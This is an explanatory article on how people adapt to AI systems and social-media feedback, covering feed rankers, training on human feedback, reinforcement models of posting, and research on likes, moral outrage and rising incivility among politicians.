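# How People Change Their Behavior in Response to AI Systems

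## How feedback from a machine can change a person

People who use AI systems adjust to them. For example, someone who posts on a social network learns which posts spread, and someone who works with a chatbot learns which requests it handles well and may start to use its phrases. Companies train these systems on records of human behavior, so the adjusted behavior can end up in the next version's training data.

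In *Twitter* (2022), the software engineer Will Larson described how fifteen years on that network changed his writing. He joined in March 2007, when the site had bookmarks called favorites but no likes. In 2016 most of his posts still drew between zero and four likes, but one, a link to an article on his blog, drew 51. Larson spent the following year refining how he combined blog posts and tweets, then settled into a routine of writing a blog post about engineering or management, breaking it into a chain of tweets, publishing the chain, and starting the next blog post. His following grew from 2,200 in 2017 to 22,000 in late 2022, when even a post that did badly might get twenty likes.

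The likes account for only part of the change. Larson learned what to post largely from his own results, but his posts also became more rehearsed and cautious, which he attributes mostly to watching other people. Companies he respected had fired friends of his over tweets he found reasonable, and he learned what to leave out largely from their experience.

### Rankers, language models and training on human feedback

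A ranker is a machine-learned system that decides which posts, pages or candidates people see, and in what order. X (2026), as Twitter is now called, has published a description of the one behind its For You feed. For each post that might go into a user's feed, a model takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of fifteen possible reactions, from liking the post to reporting it. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

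score = Σ weight × P(action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Such recorded reactions, including comments and viewing time, are called engagement.

In an invented example, a feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of the user's likely reactions, where a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more argumentative post, with chances of 4%, 6% and 0.2%, scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. The second post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

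A language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous quantity of text, to predict how a text continues. In that raw state it follows instructions poorly. Developers make it into a usable assistant partly by training on human feedback, in full "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) all the leading AI companies use. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out the steps. Developers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. (Comparisons work better than marks out of ten, because the same person may mark the same answer differently on another day.) From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x the score r(x, y). In the usual formula, the probability that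 people prefer y to a rival answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Finally the developers adjust the language model until its answers score higher with the reward model, which saves them from asking people about every answer.

A model's alignment target is the set of preferences, values or rules that developers train it to follow. With human feedback, the target is whatever the raters preferred, so nobody has to define "helpful". Some developers instead have an AI judge answers against a written list of principles, called a "constitution", so the target is a set of rules. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says that using human feedback assumes that raters can recognize a good answer and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

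Feedback from an AI system can change a person much as training changes a language model. The person writes a text, the system returns a number or a reply, and the person's next text is a little different. Levin Brinkmann of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development told Communications of the ACM, for *Role Reversals*, that he expects "a co-evolution" of people and AI. The analogy with training is limited because a model cannot decline an update, while a person can ignore the score, watch how others fare, work out the rule behind the score, or leave.

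### Four routes to a change in behavior

Reinforcement is a change in how often someone does a thing, caused by the rewards that followed it before. Psychologists often model it with a prediction error, the gap between the reward a person got and the reward the person expected:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the expected reward, r is the reward received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each prediction error changes the expectation. Someone who expects 5 likes and gets 10 has a prediction error of 5. With α = 0.1, the new expectation is 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. If the next post also gets 10 likes, the error is 4.5 and the expectation rises to 5.95. After ten such posts, the expectation is about 8.3, so the person is disappointed by a post with 5 likes, which would have met their original expectation.

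The model also needs a rule that turns expectations into behavior. A common one takes the difference in expected reward between two kinds of post and uses the same S-shaped formula as the reward model to calculate how likely the person is to choose each. Suppose a person expects 5 likes from either of two formats and picks each half the time. One surprise of the size above raises the expectation for one format to 5.5, and the person now picks it 62% of the time (if one like counts as one point in the formula). After ten surprises, the person picks it 96% of the time. In this model, small, repeated rewards can narrow what someone posts quite quickly. In *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*, Björn Lindström compared his own disappointment at photos that drew few likes to a prediction error. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social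 media engagement*, fitted a related rule to the time between people's posts.

In norm learning, or imitation, people match their behavior to what they see others do, even without a reward. Larson's caution came mostly from imitation, and a speaker who picks up a word like "delve" from a chatbot's prose is also imitating.

In strategic adaptation, a person deliberately changes what they submit to get a better result from a rule they know or guess. Adam Aleksic, a linguist who makes short videos about word origins, explains in *How Influencers Use Language to Capture Your Attention* that a video's retention rate, which measures how long people keep watching, is critical to whether the platform promotes it. He told The New York Times, for its profile *The Harvard-educated linguist breaking down 'skibidi' and 'rizz'* (2025), that he began to talk faster when he noticed that brisk videos got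 more views, and that he now re-records a video if he spoke too slowly. His faster speech seems to have started as reinforcement and become strategy, and in practice one often turns into the other. The same profile describes people on TikTok who write "seggs" for sex and "unalive" for suicide to get past content moderation. Middle schoolers have since begun to say "unalive" offline, where there is no filter to evade, so they are probably imitating others.

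A behavior people adopt to influence an AI can also become a habit. In a study reported by Communications of the ACM, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI refused unfair offers more often, at their own expense, because they wanted the AI to learn fairness. They continued to do so later, when no AI was involved.

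The composition effect is different in kind because a group's average changes when its membership changes, even if no individual does. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users write 10-word prompts and 20% write 50-word prompts. The mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 words. A year later, the users are split evenly between the two groups, and the mean is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 words. The average prompt is two-thirds longer, although nobody has changed how they write.

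A change in who uses a system can also hide a real change in behavior. Suppose 80% of users write 10-word prompts and the other 20% write 50-word prompts, so the average is 18 words. Over a year, the short prompts grow to 12 words and the long ones to 60, while newcomers raise the share of short-prompt users to 90%. The average falls to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 60 = 16.8 words, even though every user's prompts got longer. The change in membership lowered the average by 4 words, and the longer prompts raised it by only 2.8.

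In a discussion, it matters who talks most as well as who is present. *Inequalities in online discourse*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which Lisa Oswald and her team assigned 520 Americans to six Reddit discussion rooms to argue about politics for four weeks. When a few people do much of the talking, extreme opinions can seem more widespread than they are. In an average over comments, a person who writes forty comments is counted forty times.

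### Telling the routes apart

Following the same people over time solves most of the composition problem. If a thousand users who wrote 10-word prompts in January write 20-word prompts in December, the users themselves have changed. The results can still mislead if many of the original group quit, because those who stay may be the ones who were changing anyway.

A correlation between likes and later posting also doesn't show that the likes caused the posting. A poster who has become funnier will get more likes and may post more for other reasons. Researchers can address this by randomizing the feedback. *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016) did so indirectly. Facebook randomly made the comment box or earlier comments more visible under some users' posts than under others', which led friends to respond more for reasons unrelated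 to what those users had written. Compared with the experimental estimates, estimates from non-randomized data were too high in some cases and too low in others.

In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2021) anonymously assigned Reddit's Gold Award at random to posts by 905 users over two months. Recipients then wrote longer and more frequent posts, and their new posts more closely resembled the ones that had received awards. Reinforcement predicts that people will produce more of what was rewarded, so this resemblance is better evidence of reinforcement than the increase in writing, which general encouragement could also explain.

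Separating the effect of rewards from the effect of examples takes an experiment that controls both. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues built a simulated Twitter where participants first scrolled through twelve tweets, which were mostly outraged for one group and all neutral for the other. Participants then chose what to post thirty times and received likes after each choice. Because the feeds were assigned at random, a difference between the groups on the first choice, before anyone had received likes, must come from the examples, while any change over the later choices can come from the likes.

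Strategic behavior is often recognizable by its timing. Someone who rewrites a web page on the day a search engine announces a new rule has not yet received any reward under that rule. It also helps to compare how people behave where the feedback is missing. A creator who says "unalive" on TikTok but "suicide" among friends is still working around a filter.

### How much of the reward comes from the machine

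Likes come from people, but the ranker determines who sees a post and therefore how many people can like it. If n people see a post and a fraction p of them like it, the poster receives r = n × p likes.

The earlier jump from 5 likes to 10 could have come from the ranker or from the readers. Perhaps the ranker showed the second post to 1,000 people instead of 500, and one in a hundred liked it both times. Or perhaps 500 people saw each post and twice as many liked the second. The prediction-error rule gives 5.5 either way, because the person responds to the total. Both can also contribute, since a ranker may show a post to more people because of early reactions. Brady and colleagues point out that feed algorithms can influence what users learn in this way. That makes it plausible that the ranker affects learning, but a study still has to show it, for example by comparing a ranked feed with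 a chronological one. Larson reports likes but not view counts, so his 51 likes could reflect a better post, a better position in the feed, or luck.

In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of X's code would bring clarity, because the role of the company's Grok model in prioritizing posts remained unclear.

People also respond to an audience without a ranked feed. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) cites a study by Zhang and Zhu, which found that when China blocked Wikipedia on the mainland, contributors unaffected by the block wrote less once they had lost part of their readership. This suggests that ranking does not account for the whole effect of attention.

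A chatbot's reply comes directly from the model rather than from a crowd, though past raters' choices have shaped it. Srinivasan created something similar on Reddit by having OpenAI's language model write relevant comments and a network of bots post them under randomly chosen users' posts, while tracking some 90,000 people. Over the next week, users who received three comments produced 15% more posts, while those who received six produced no more than those who received none. The six-comment batches drew more downvotes and more accusations that the commenters were bots. When Srinivasan split the comments by how readers received them, the well-received ones raised output and the others lowered it. The evidence that poor reception explains the six-comment result is weaker than the evidence for the 15% increase, because Srinivasan randomized who got comments but not how good the comments were.

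Those comments could pass for human, but Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested feedback from an openly identified bot in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They gave Reddit users awards with a short message, either from an apparent person or from an account that introduced itself as a bot, and compared them with users who got nothing, for 2,442 observations in all. No version of the award made people post more. Users who were told by the bot that they had won a lottery posted less over the next twelve hours than the comparison group, but the study made many comparisons without statistically correcting for them, so that drop could be due to chance.

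This contradicts the earlier Gold Award experiment on the same site, and Oda and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Their groups were smaller, so they could have missed a weak effect. Their awards came with a sender's name and a message, which some recipients may have read as an invitation to chat. Reddit had also rebuilt the award system in the meantime. According to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), it removed awards in September 2023 and brought a version back in May 2024. More speculatively, they suggest that users have grown warier of gestures that take little effort, now that platforms push harder for money and AI agents are common.

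## What posters learn from likes and shares, 2009 to 2021

Facebook introduced its like button in 2009. Over the next decade, people often compared social media to a Skinner box, the cage in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner's animals learned to press a lever for food, with posting as the lever press and likes as the food. The comparison became popular before there was much evidence for it. When Lindström and colleagues reviewed the research in 2021, most studies had relied on self-reports, and the few that measured behavior had conflicting results. In one, people who got more replies on a discussion forum later spent more of their time there, as the comparison would suggest. In another, people whose posts drew negative ratings went on to write worse posts, although punishment should have led to better ones.

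### Learning when to post

An animal that can press a lever whenever it wants presses faster when food comes at a higher rate. Learning theory explains this with two costs. Acting quickly takes effort, while acting slowly means missing rewards, and the animal misses more when rewards are plentiful. Lindström and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the time between a person's posts. In their model, a post that earns R likes after a gap of τ days has a net value of

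δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

C measures how much the effort of posting bothers the user, and τ is the time between posts, so the effort penalty C/τ is high when posts come in quick succession. R̄ is the user's running estimate of the average reward, and R̄ × τ is the reward the user expects to miss by waiting.

Suppose C is 8 and the average reward, R̄, is 2. The total penalty is 8 + 2 = 10 for a one-day gap between posts, 4 + 4 = 8 for a two-day gap, and 2 + 8 = 10 for a four-day gap, so two days is best. If R̄ rises to 8, the penalty is 8 + 8 = 16 for a one-day gap and 4 + 16 = 20 for a two-day gap, so one day is now best. In general, the best gap is √(C/R̄), so the average reward has to quadruple to halve the gap.

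Users don't have to do this arithmetic for the model to work. The model gives each user a typical gap and draws the actual gaps at random around it. When a user waits longer than last time, the typical gap shrinks if the result is disappointing (δ is negative) and grows if it is better than expected. The same δ also updates R̄, much as the prediction error updated expectations in the previous section.

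The researchers fitted the model to about a million posts by 2,039 Instagram users and 2,127 members of three forums, on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate. It also fit the data better than versions that left out either effort or the average reward, and better than a model of how animals forage. When an Instagram user's estimated average reward was high rather than low, the next post came about 18%, or roughly eight hours, sooner. On the forums, it came 8% to 18% sooner.

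Those percentages don't measure the effect of likes directly, because R̄ comes from a model fitted to the same posting times. However, past likes also helped predict the next gap in a simpler test that accounted for earlier gaps. When the researchers sorted users by their fitted parameters, one of the four resulting groups hardly responded to likes.

These patterns are only correlations, so Lindström's team also ran an experiment, reported in *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* For 25 minutes, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted and receive likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post earned 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. So likes can affect how soon people post again, at least within a single session.

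Later work with the same model suggests caution about using it to describe individuals. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) fitted it to 16,613 Instagram users and found that adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher than adults'. Individuals varied so much, however, that the gap between the groups was only 0.08 standard deviations. In a test on simulated users with known learning rates, the model's estimates correlated only 0.18 with the true values. The model could detect a difference between large groups but could not reliably estimate one person's learning rate. In the paper's experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes hurt adolescents' mood more than adults', but its effect on posting speed did not differ between the two groups.

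### Learning what to post

Lindström and colleagues treated all posts alike, so their results can't show whether likes make people funnier, angrier or more careful. Brady and colleagues studied one kind of content, moral outrage. They counted a tweet as moral outrage if the writer seemed to be reacting to a moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished.

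They trained a classifier to find such tweets automatically, using 26,000 labeled examples from five public controversies, including Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane. The classifier matched the human label for 75% of tweets. Its results correlated only weakly with those of a general negative-sentiment classifier, so it was detecting more than negativity.

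They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Kavanaugh and were, on the whole, politically engaged. The others had tweeted about United and were less so. For each user and day, the researchers estimated a regression of roughly this form:

log(expected outraged tweets today) = a + b × (feedback on yesterday's outraged tweets) + controls

Feedback here means likes and shares. The controls included how much the user tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week, and how much feedback their other tweets got. The last control matters because people tend to tweet more of everything when they get more feedback.

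The coefficient b was 0.03 in the Kavanaugh sample and 0.02 in the United sample. Brady and colleagues interpret this as a 2–3% increase in outrage the next day when feedback for outrage doubles, for example from 5 to 10 likes and shares. Someone who would otherwise have posted two outraged tweets would post about 2.05 on average. The same analysis of negative sentiment showed a smaller effect in the Kavanaugh sample and none in the United sample.

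If likes and shares reinforce outrage, users should express more of it after getting more feedback than usual and less after getting less. To test this, the researchers compared each day's feedback for outrage with the average over the seven days before. For a user who usually got 5 likes and shares, 8 counted as a positive surprise of 3, and 3 counted as a disappointment of 2. Positive surprises preceded more outrage in both samples. Disappointments preceded less outrage among the Kavanaugh users but had no reliable effect among the United users. Brady and colleagues suggest that users overlook a missing like more easily than one they receive. That may be right, but half of the theory's most specific prediction still failed in one of the two samples.

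Feedback also had a weaker effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. They may have made their larger adjustments years earlier, in which case the study underestimates how much newcomers learn. But they may also have stopped paying attention to likes, or people who cared a lot about likes may have been more likely to quit.

Users whose networks were more politically extreme also posted more outrage than their own politics would predict, and feedback affected them less. This fits norm learning, since someone who can see from others' posts that outrage is normal doesn't need likes to find out. The evidence is indirect because the researchers used political extremity as a stand-in for outrage, which they couldn't measure in each of the networks' more than 27 million accounts. People who are already outraged may also choose to follow more extreme accounts.

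Two experiments, with 120 people each, dealt with that problem by assigning the network at random. In the simulated Twitter described in the previous section, participants who had scrolled through mostly outraged tweets favored an outraged tweet for their own first post by odds of about 5 to 1. Those who had seen only neutral tweets tended to choose a neutral one. In one experiment, outrage earned more likes for everyone, and both groups chose it more often over time. The group that had seen neutral tweets learned faster from the likes, probably because it had more to learn.

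In the other experiment, participants earned more likes for whichever style they had seen in their feed. Those rewarded for neutral tweets chose them more and more often. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on which the audience rewards.

These experiments are better evidence than the Twitter data for the effect of examples and rewards, but they don't cleanly isolate reinforcement. The researchers told participants to work out what their new network liked and offered a bonus for collecting likes, so choosing outrage was partly a deliberate strategy. People using Twitter in everyday life may have no such goal.

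Molly Crockett, the study's senior author, called the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model" in the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. The study supports part of her argument, that people post more outrage when it is rewarded, and earlier research supports another part, that outrage draws a lot of engagement. But the researchers did not vary the ranking algorithm or compare platforms with different business models, so her full claim goes beyond their data.

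### Where habit comes in

People can also post out of habit. Anderson and Wood (2021) argue that social media use becomes automatic as people associate it with familiar cues, and that habit can keep them using a site when they would rather stop. Rewards matter while a habit is forming but much less afterward.

*Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation, followed the posts of 400 Twitter users for two weeks. The most frequent posters kept posting whether their last post had drawn more or less response than usual. Similarly, Neuroscience News reports that people with strong posting habits said they cared about others' reactions but posted at about the same rate however many likes they got.

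Turner, Gunschera and colleagues combined the two explanations into one model in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Nature Communications, June 2026). They analyzed tweets from 2011 to 2020 by 2,696 users who had volunteered their Twitter names while filling in a happiness questionnaire on a university website. In the model, a user's planned gap before the next post is a weighted average of a habitual gap, based only on how often they have posted recently, and a gap based on the likes they expect. If the habitual gap is two days, the gap based on expected likes is one day, and habit has a weight of 0.7, the planned gap is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 days.

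The mixed model explained the data better than habit alone, reward learning alone, or the model from Lindström and colleagues, so some of what looked like reward learning in 2021 may have been habit. Lindström and colleagues mainly compared their model with one in which a person posts at a constant average rate. But people post more in some months than in others, and a model that adjusts to recent experience can follow those swings better than a constant rate can, even if the swings arise partly because people who have been posting often tend to continue.

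Users still learned from rewards. They tended to post again sooner after a post did better than expected, and simulated users who acted only on habit showed no such pattern. The effect was almost three times as large in the real data as in simulations of the mixed model, so that model probably underestimates reward learning.

More frequent posters and older users relied slightly more on habit. Posting frequency accounts for about 1% of the variation in the weight on habit, and age for about 0.4%. Men also had a slightly higher weight than women, but that difference was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction chosen in advance. These results are too weak to support generalizations about how young women and older men respond to likes.

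The mixed model assumes that all posts are the same kind of action and that the likes a post receives don't depend on how long the user waited before posting it. The second assumption may well be false on a ranked feed, because frequent posting can change how many people see each post.

*The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (Mirea, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the overall effect of likes look less certain. It analyzes 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users in three datasets to test whether people posted more than usual on the day after their posts drew more likes than usual. They did in the largest dataset, but another showed no clear relationship, and in the third they posted slightly less. In all three datasets, the link between likes and later posting was slightly more positive for people with a depression diagnosis or more depressive symptoms.

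The negative result may come from people who rarely got many likes, since the link was weaker among them. How likes are measured may matter too. Turner and colleagues point out that researchers have used the likes on the last post, the previous day's average, and the difference from the previous week, and it isn't obvious which of these a person learns from. Turner and colleagues analyze the data post by post, while Mirea and colleagues group posts by day.

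Even when people learn from rewards, "addiction" may be the wrong word. Gunschera et al. (2026) tested viewers rather than posters, in two experiments on TikTok. People who described themselves as addicted did not show a stronger desire for its videos than others did. They also did not show a standard laboratory sign of compulsive habit, which is continuing to work for videos that have lost their appeal.

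### How far a small effect can add up

Brady and colleagues argue that an increase of 2–3% can become substantial over time, across a network, or for people with large followings. But each increase requires another doubling of feedback. Growth of 2.5% a day would more than double a user's outrage in 30 days, but a user who started at 5 likes would need more than five billion by the end of the month to sustain it.

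A more realistic case is a user whose feedback for outrage doubles once and stays there. If a fraction φ of each day's extra outrage carries over to the next day, the total increase approaches

2.5% / (1 − φ)

With no carryover, the increase stays at 2.5%. If half carries over, it reaches 5%, and if nine-tenths does, it reaches 25%. The size of the increase therefore depends on φ, the fraction that carries over, which can't be determined from the next-day effect alone. The prediction-error account also gives a reason to expect the increase to fade, because doubled feedback stops being a surprise once the user expects it.

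Public figures can see far larger jumps in feedback, so learning from it is one possible explanation for politicians' incivility. If every further doubling added the same 2.5%, a thousandfold rise (about ten doublings) would raise outrage the next day by about 28%. That would be noticeable, but the calculation extends the estimate well beyond ordinary variation in likes.

The failed half of the prediction-error test also matters here because, if people learn from good surprises but not from disappointments, ordinary ups and downs in feedback will increase outrage over the years. The ups and downs will roughly cancel out if people learn from both, as the Kavanaugh sample suggests they do. The United sample is too imprecise to settle the question. Turner and colleagues looked for a similar imbalance in the timing of posts and found little evidence of one in their confirmatory sample.

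If users would otherwise have posted a million outraged tweets, a 2.5% increase adds 25,000. A larger network would add more tweets, but the percentage would grow only if the extra tweets led other people to express more outrage, for example by making it look normal. The experiments make that plausible, but they tested only how a single participant reacts to a feed, not whether the effect passes from one user to the next.

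Likes also may not have caused even the original 2–3% in the Twitter data. A scandal that lasts two days can bring a user many likes on the first day and give them more to be angry about on the second. Brady and colleagues found that their result held when they accounted for events on particular days, but this check could miss a controversy confined to one community. An outraged tweet that does well may also start an argument, leading its author to post more outrage the next day in response to replies.

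If the ranker starts to favor outrage, a user's outraged tweets will collect more likes, and the user's own feed will also contain more outrage. The user may then be copying the feed, which a study could mistake for a response to likes. Randomizing likes on a real platform would separate the two explanations, but Brady and colleagues have ethical concerns about doing this to users who don't know about it. They suggest recruiting volunteers instead.

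## Whether public argument became ruder, 2009 to 2026

Brady and colleagues' Twitter data suggest that people learn from likes to post more outrage. If so, public argument may have become ruder as it moved onto platforms that count likes. Researchers have looked for such a change mostly among politicians, who post often, want publicity and leave a public record that goes back years. These studies usually measure incivility, meaning language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful. Incivility overlaps with outrage, but a tweet can show either without the other.

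### Members of Congress on Twitter

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. They used Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, which gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely a reader is to find it rude or disrespectful. The average score rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019, an increase of 23%. Scores of individual tweets typically differ from the average by about 10 points, so the increase was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most tweets were still polite in 2019. For comparison, a tweet that year accusing Virginia's governor of proudly endorsing infanticide scored 48.

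The average could have risen because ruder people won seats, a composition effect. To check this, the researchers fitted four models of how the score changed over time, each accounting for more of the differences between politicians and between sessions of Congress.

| What the model accounts for | Rise per year, in points | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 0.332 | 100% |
| Each politician's usual level | 0.231 | 70% |
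| Each politician's and each session's usual level | 0.252 | 76% |
| The same, with a separate trend for each politician and session | 0.253 | 76% |

Roughly three-quarters of the rise, or 2.5 points per decade, occurred within individual politicians' accounts. Turnover in Congress explains only part of the rest. Twitter supplied at most 3,240 tweets per account, so the sample lacks many early tweets by the heaviest users, who also tended to be ruder. This makes the early years look more polite than they were.

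According to *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, a press release from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, tweets about Donald Trump accounted for much of the rise in incivility in Congress, and incivility grew most among liberal Democrats. Trump's own average incivility rose from 18.8 in 2017 to 23.0 in 2019, while Barack Obama's had stayed around 13.4. But incivility in Congress still rose when Frimer and colleagues controlled for mentions of Trump, partisanship, moral outrage, or the changing age, race and gender of members. General negativity fell over the same period, so it can't explain the rise.

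### What rude tweets earned

Uncivil tweets got more likes and retweets than civil ones, and the gap grew. In 2009 an uncivil tweet got about twice as many retweets as a civil one and 1.3 times as many likes. By 2019 it got nearly 15 times as many retweets and nearly 8 times as many likes.

These ratios compare a tweet scoring 100 with one scoring 0, and few real tweets score near 100. If each extra point of toxicity multiplies retweets by the same factor, as in the underlying model, a tweet 10 points more toxic than another got about 7% more retweets in 2009 and about 30% more in 2019. A politician could plausibly notice a 30% difference, but it is much smaller than a fifteenfold one.

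Frimer and colleagues then tested whether the growing reward explained the growing incivility. They first used a mediation analysis, which measures how much of a trend remains after controlling for a possible cause. The rise in incivility shrank by 74% when they controlled for the growing reward in likes, and disappeared when they controlled for the growing reward in retweets. None of the political and demographic explanations accounted for nearly as much of the rise. This result is limited because both trends ran through the same ten years. If events made politicians and their followers angrier together, politicians would write ruder tweets and followers would share them more, even if no politician looked at the like and retweet counts.

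The second test uses the order of events within each account. It is a Granger causality analysis, which checks whether one thing helps predict another beyond what the second thing's own past already predicts:

future incivility = a × past incivility + b × past reward for incivility + e

Future incivility is the average toxicity score of a politician's next 50 tweets, and past incivility is the average for the last 50. The coefficient a measures how far a politician's tone persists. The past reward for incivility is the slope of likes against toxicity over the last 50 tweets, so it is zero if rude and polite tweets got equally many likes and positive if the rude ones got more. The error term e is the part of future incivility that the equation doesn't predict. If b is positive, politicians become ruder after a stretch in which rude tweets got unusually many likes compared with polite ones.

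The estimate of b was 3.51 for likes and 4.34 for retweets, both clearly above zero, and windows of 30 or 80 tweets gave similar results. Politicians tended to get ruder after rude tweets had done well. However, as with the Twitter data on outrage, a long-running controversy could have produced the same pattern.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. If the slopes use natural logarithms of the retweet counts, going from a twofold to a fifteenfold advantage raises the slope by about 0.02 per point of toxicity. Multiplying by 4.34 gives an increase of 0.09 points in the next 50 tweets, compared with a total rise of 2.7 points. Persistence adds to this, as carryover did for outrage, so the long-run increase is 0.09 / (1 − a), or 0.18 points if a is 0.5 and 0.9 points if a is 0.9. Slopes estimated from only 50 tweets are also noisy, which tends to make b too low. Even so, this equation suggests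 that rewards played a smaller role than the mediation analysis found, which attributed the whole rise to retweets.

If the platform's rewards caused the rise, politicians should not have become ruder in settings without likes. Frimer and colleagues found no increase in rudeness in congressional floor speeches from 1995 to 2020 or in presidential debates from 1976 to 2016, and possibly a decline. This fits their explanation, but also the simpler idea that people are more polite face to face. There may also be a measurement problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If that limit applied to the floor speeches, the flat trend covers little more than the courtesies at the start of each speech.

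When people outside Twitter rated politicians' tweets, they tended to dislike the ones with the most likes. Frimer and colleagues explain this by exposure. A tweet that reaches 10,000 people and pleases 2% of them gets 200 likes, while one that reaches 1,000 people and pleases 10% gets only 100. Rude tweets spread further because people retweet them, often for entertainment, but they earned fewer likes per retweet than polite ones. A politician who treats likes as approval may therefore be learning to write tweets that most readers dislike.

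### Politicians in other countries

In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) analyzed 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries from May 2017 to March 2022. The language model GPT-4.1 rated each tweet from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil) without being told who wrote it. The share of tweets rated 2 or more, which they call severe incivility, rose from about 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–2022. When milder incivility is included, the share rose from 17.9% to 23.5%.

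GPT-4.1's ratings were checked against 1,200 tweets that four people coded by hand. The model agreed with the human coders about as well as the two main coders agreed with each other. It missed about a third of the severe tweets, and about a sixth of the tweets it flagged as severe were not.

To separate changes in behavior from changes in who was tweeting, the study held each party family's share of the tweets at its 2017 level and let only its rate of incivility change. The change in rates accounted for about 87% of the rise. Severe incivility increased from 0.9% to 4.4% of tweets among conservative parties, from 2.6% to 5.6% among social democrats and from 3.4% to 8.8% on the radical left. Nationalist and radical-right parties had the highest rate throughout. It rose from 10.1% to about 15.8% in 2020, then fell to 12.7%.

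The 87% figure is for parties, however, and a party can become ruder by electing ruder members. The party study shows that the rise was widespread, but only the American study follows individual politicians. It shows that, at least in Congress, much of the rise came from members becoming ruder on their own accounts.

All these politicians used the same platform, so rewards on Twitter can't explain why the trend differed so much between countries. Severe incivility rose by 4.7 percentage points in Spain and Australia and fell by the same amount in Greece, where the far-right party Golden Dawn collapsed after courts convicted its leaders. The odds that a tweet was severely uncivil were 38% lower for governing parties than for opposition parties. This suggests that parties use incivility strategically, since an opposition party gains more from attacking and has less to lose. Ballard, DeTamble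 and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility in Congressional Tweets*, likewise treat rudeness in Congress as a possible strategic tool.

Hostility toward opponents attracts attention outside the United States. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) found that Swedish politicians' tweets attacking other parties got more likes and retweets than those praising their own side. But Törnberg and Chueri say they can't tell from their data whether mainstream parties were responding to such rewards or copying radical competitors.

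### Ordinary users

The evidence for a rise among the general public is much weaker. Frimer and colleagues also scored about a million tweets by ordinary Americans and found that the average score rose from 21.1 in 2009 to 27.0 in 2019. That 28% increase is larger than the increase in Congress, but it depends heavily on the first and last years. The trend line through all the years rises by only 1.7 points per decade, less than the trend line for Congress. The sample also doesn't follow the same people over the decade, and Twitter's users changed a great deal during it.

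Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, took a longer view. They collected about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, starting in 1989 with Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. They counted a comment as toxic if its Perspective score was above 60. A selection of their 25 datasets shows no obvious upward trend:

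| Comments | Period | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet, politics | 1992–2005 | 8% |
| Usenet, news | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| Facebook, news | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| YouTube, news | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Twitter, news | 2020–2022 | 7% |
| Reddit, science | 2018–2022 | 1% |
| Voat, politics | 2014–2020 | 19% |

Toxicity differed more between communities than between decades. Voat, a lightly moderated rival to Reddit, was more than twice as toxic as Usenet, while Reddit's science discussions were hardly toxic. Almost everywhere, longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments, and people were no more likely to leave toxic conversations than other ones. Likes did not increase with toxicity beyond a score of 60, so there was no sign that users rewarded the worst comments.

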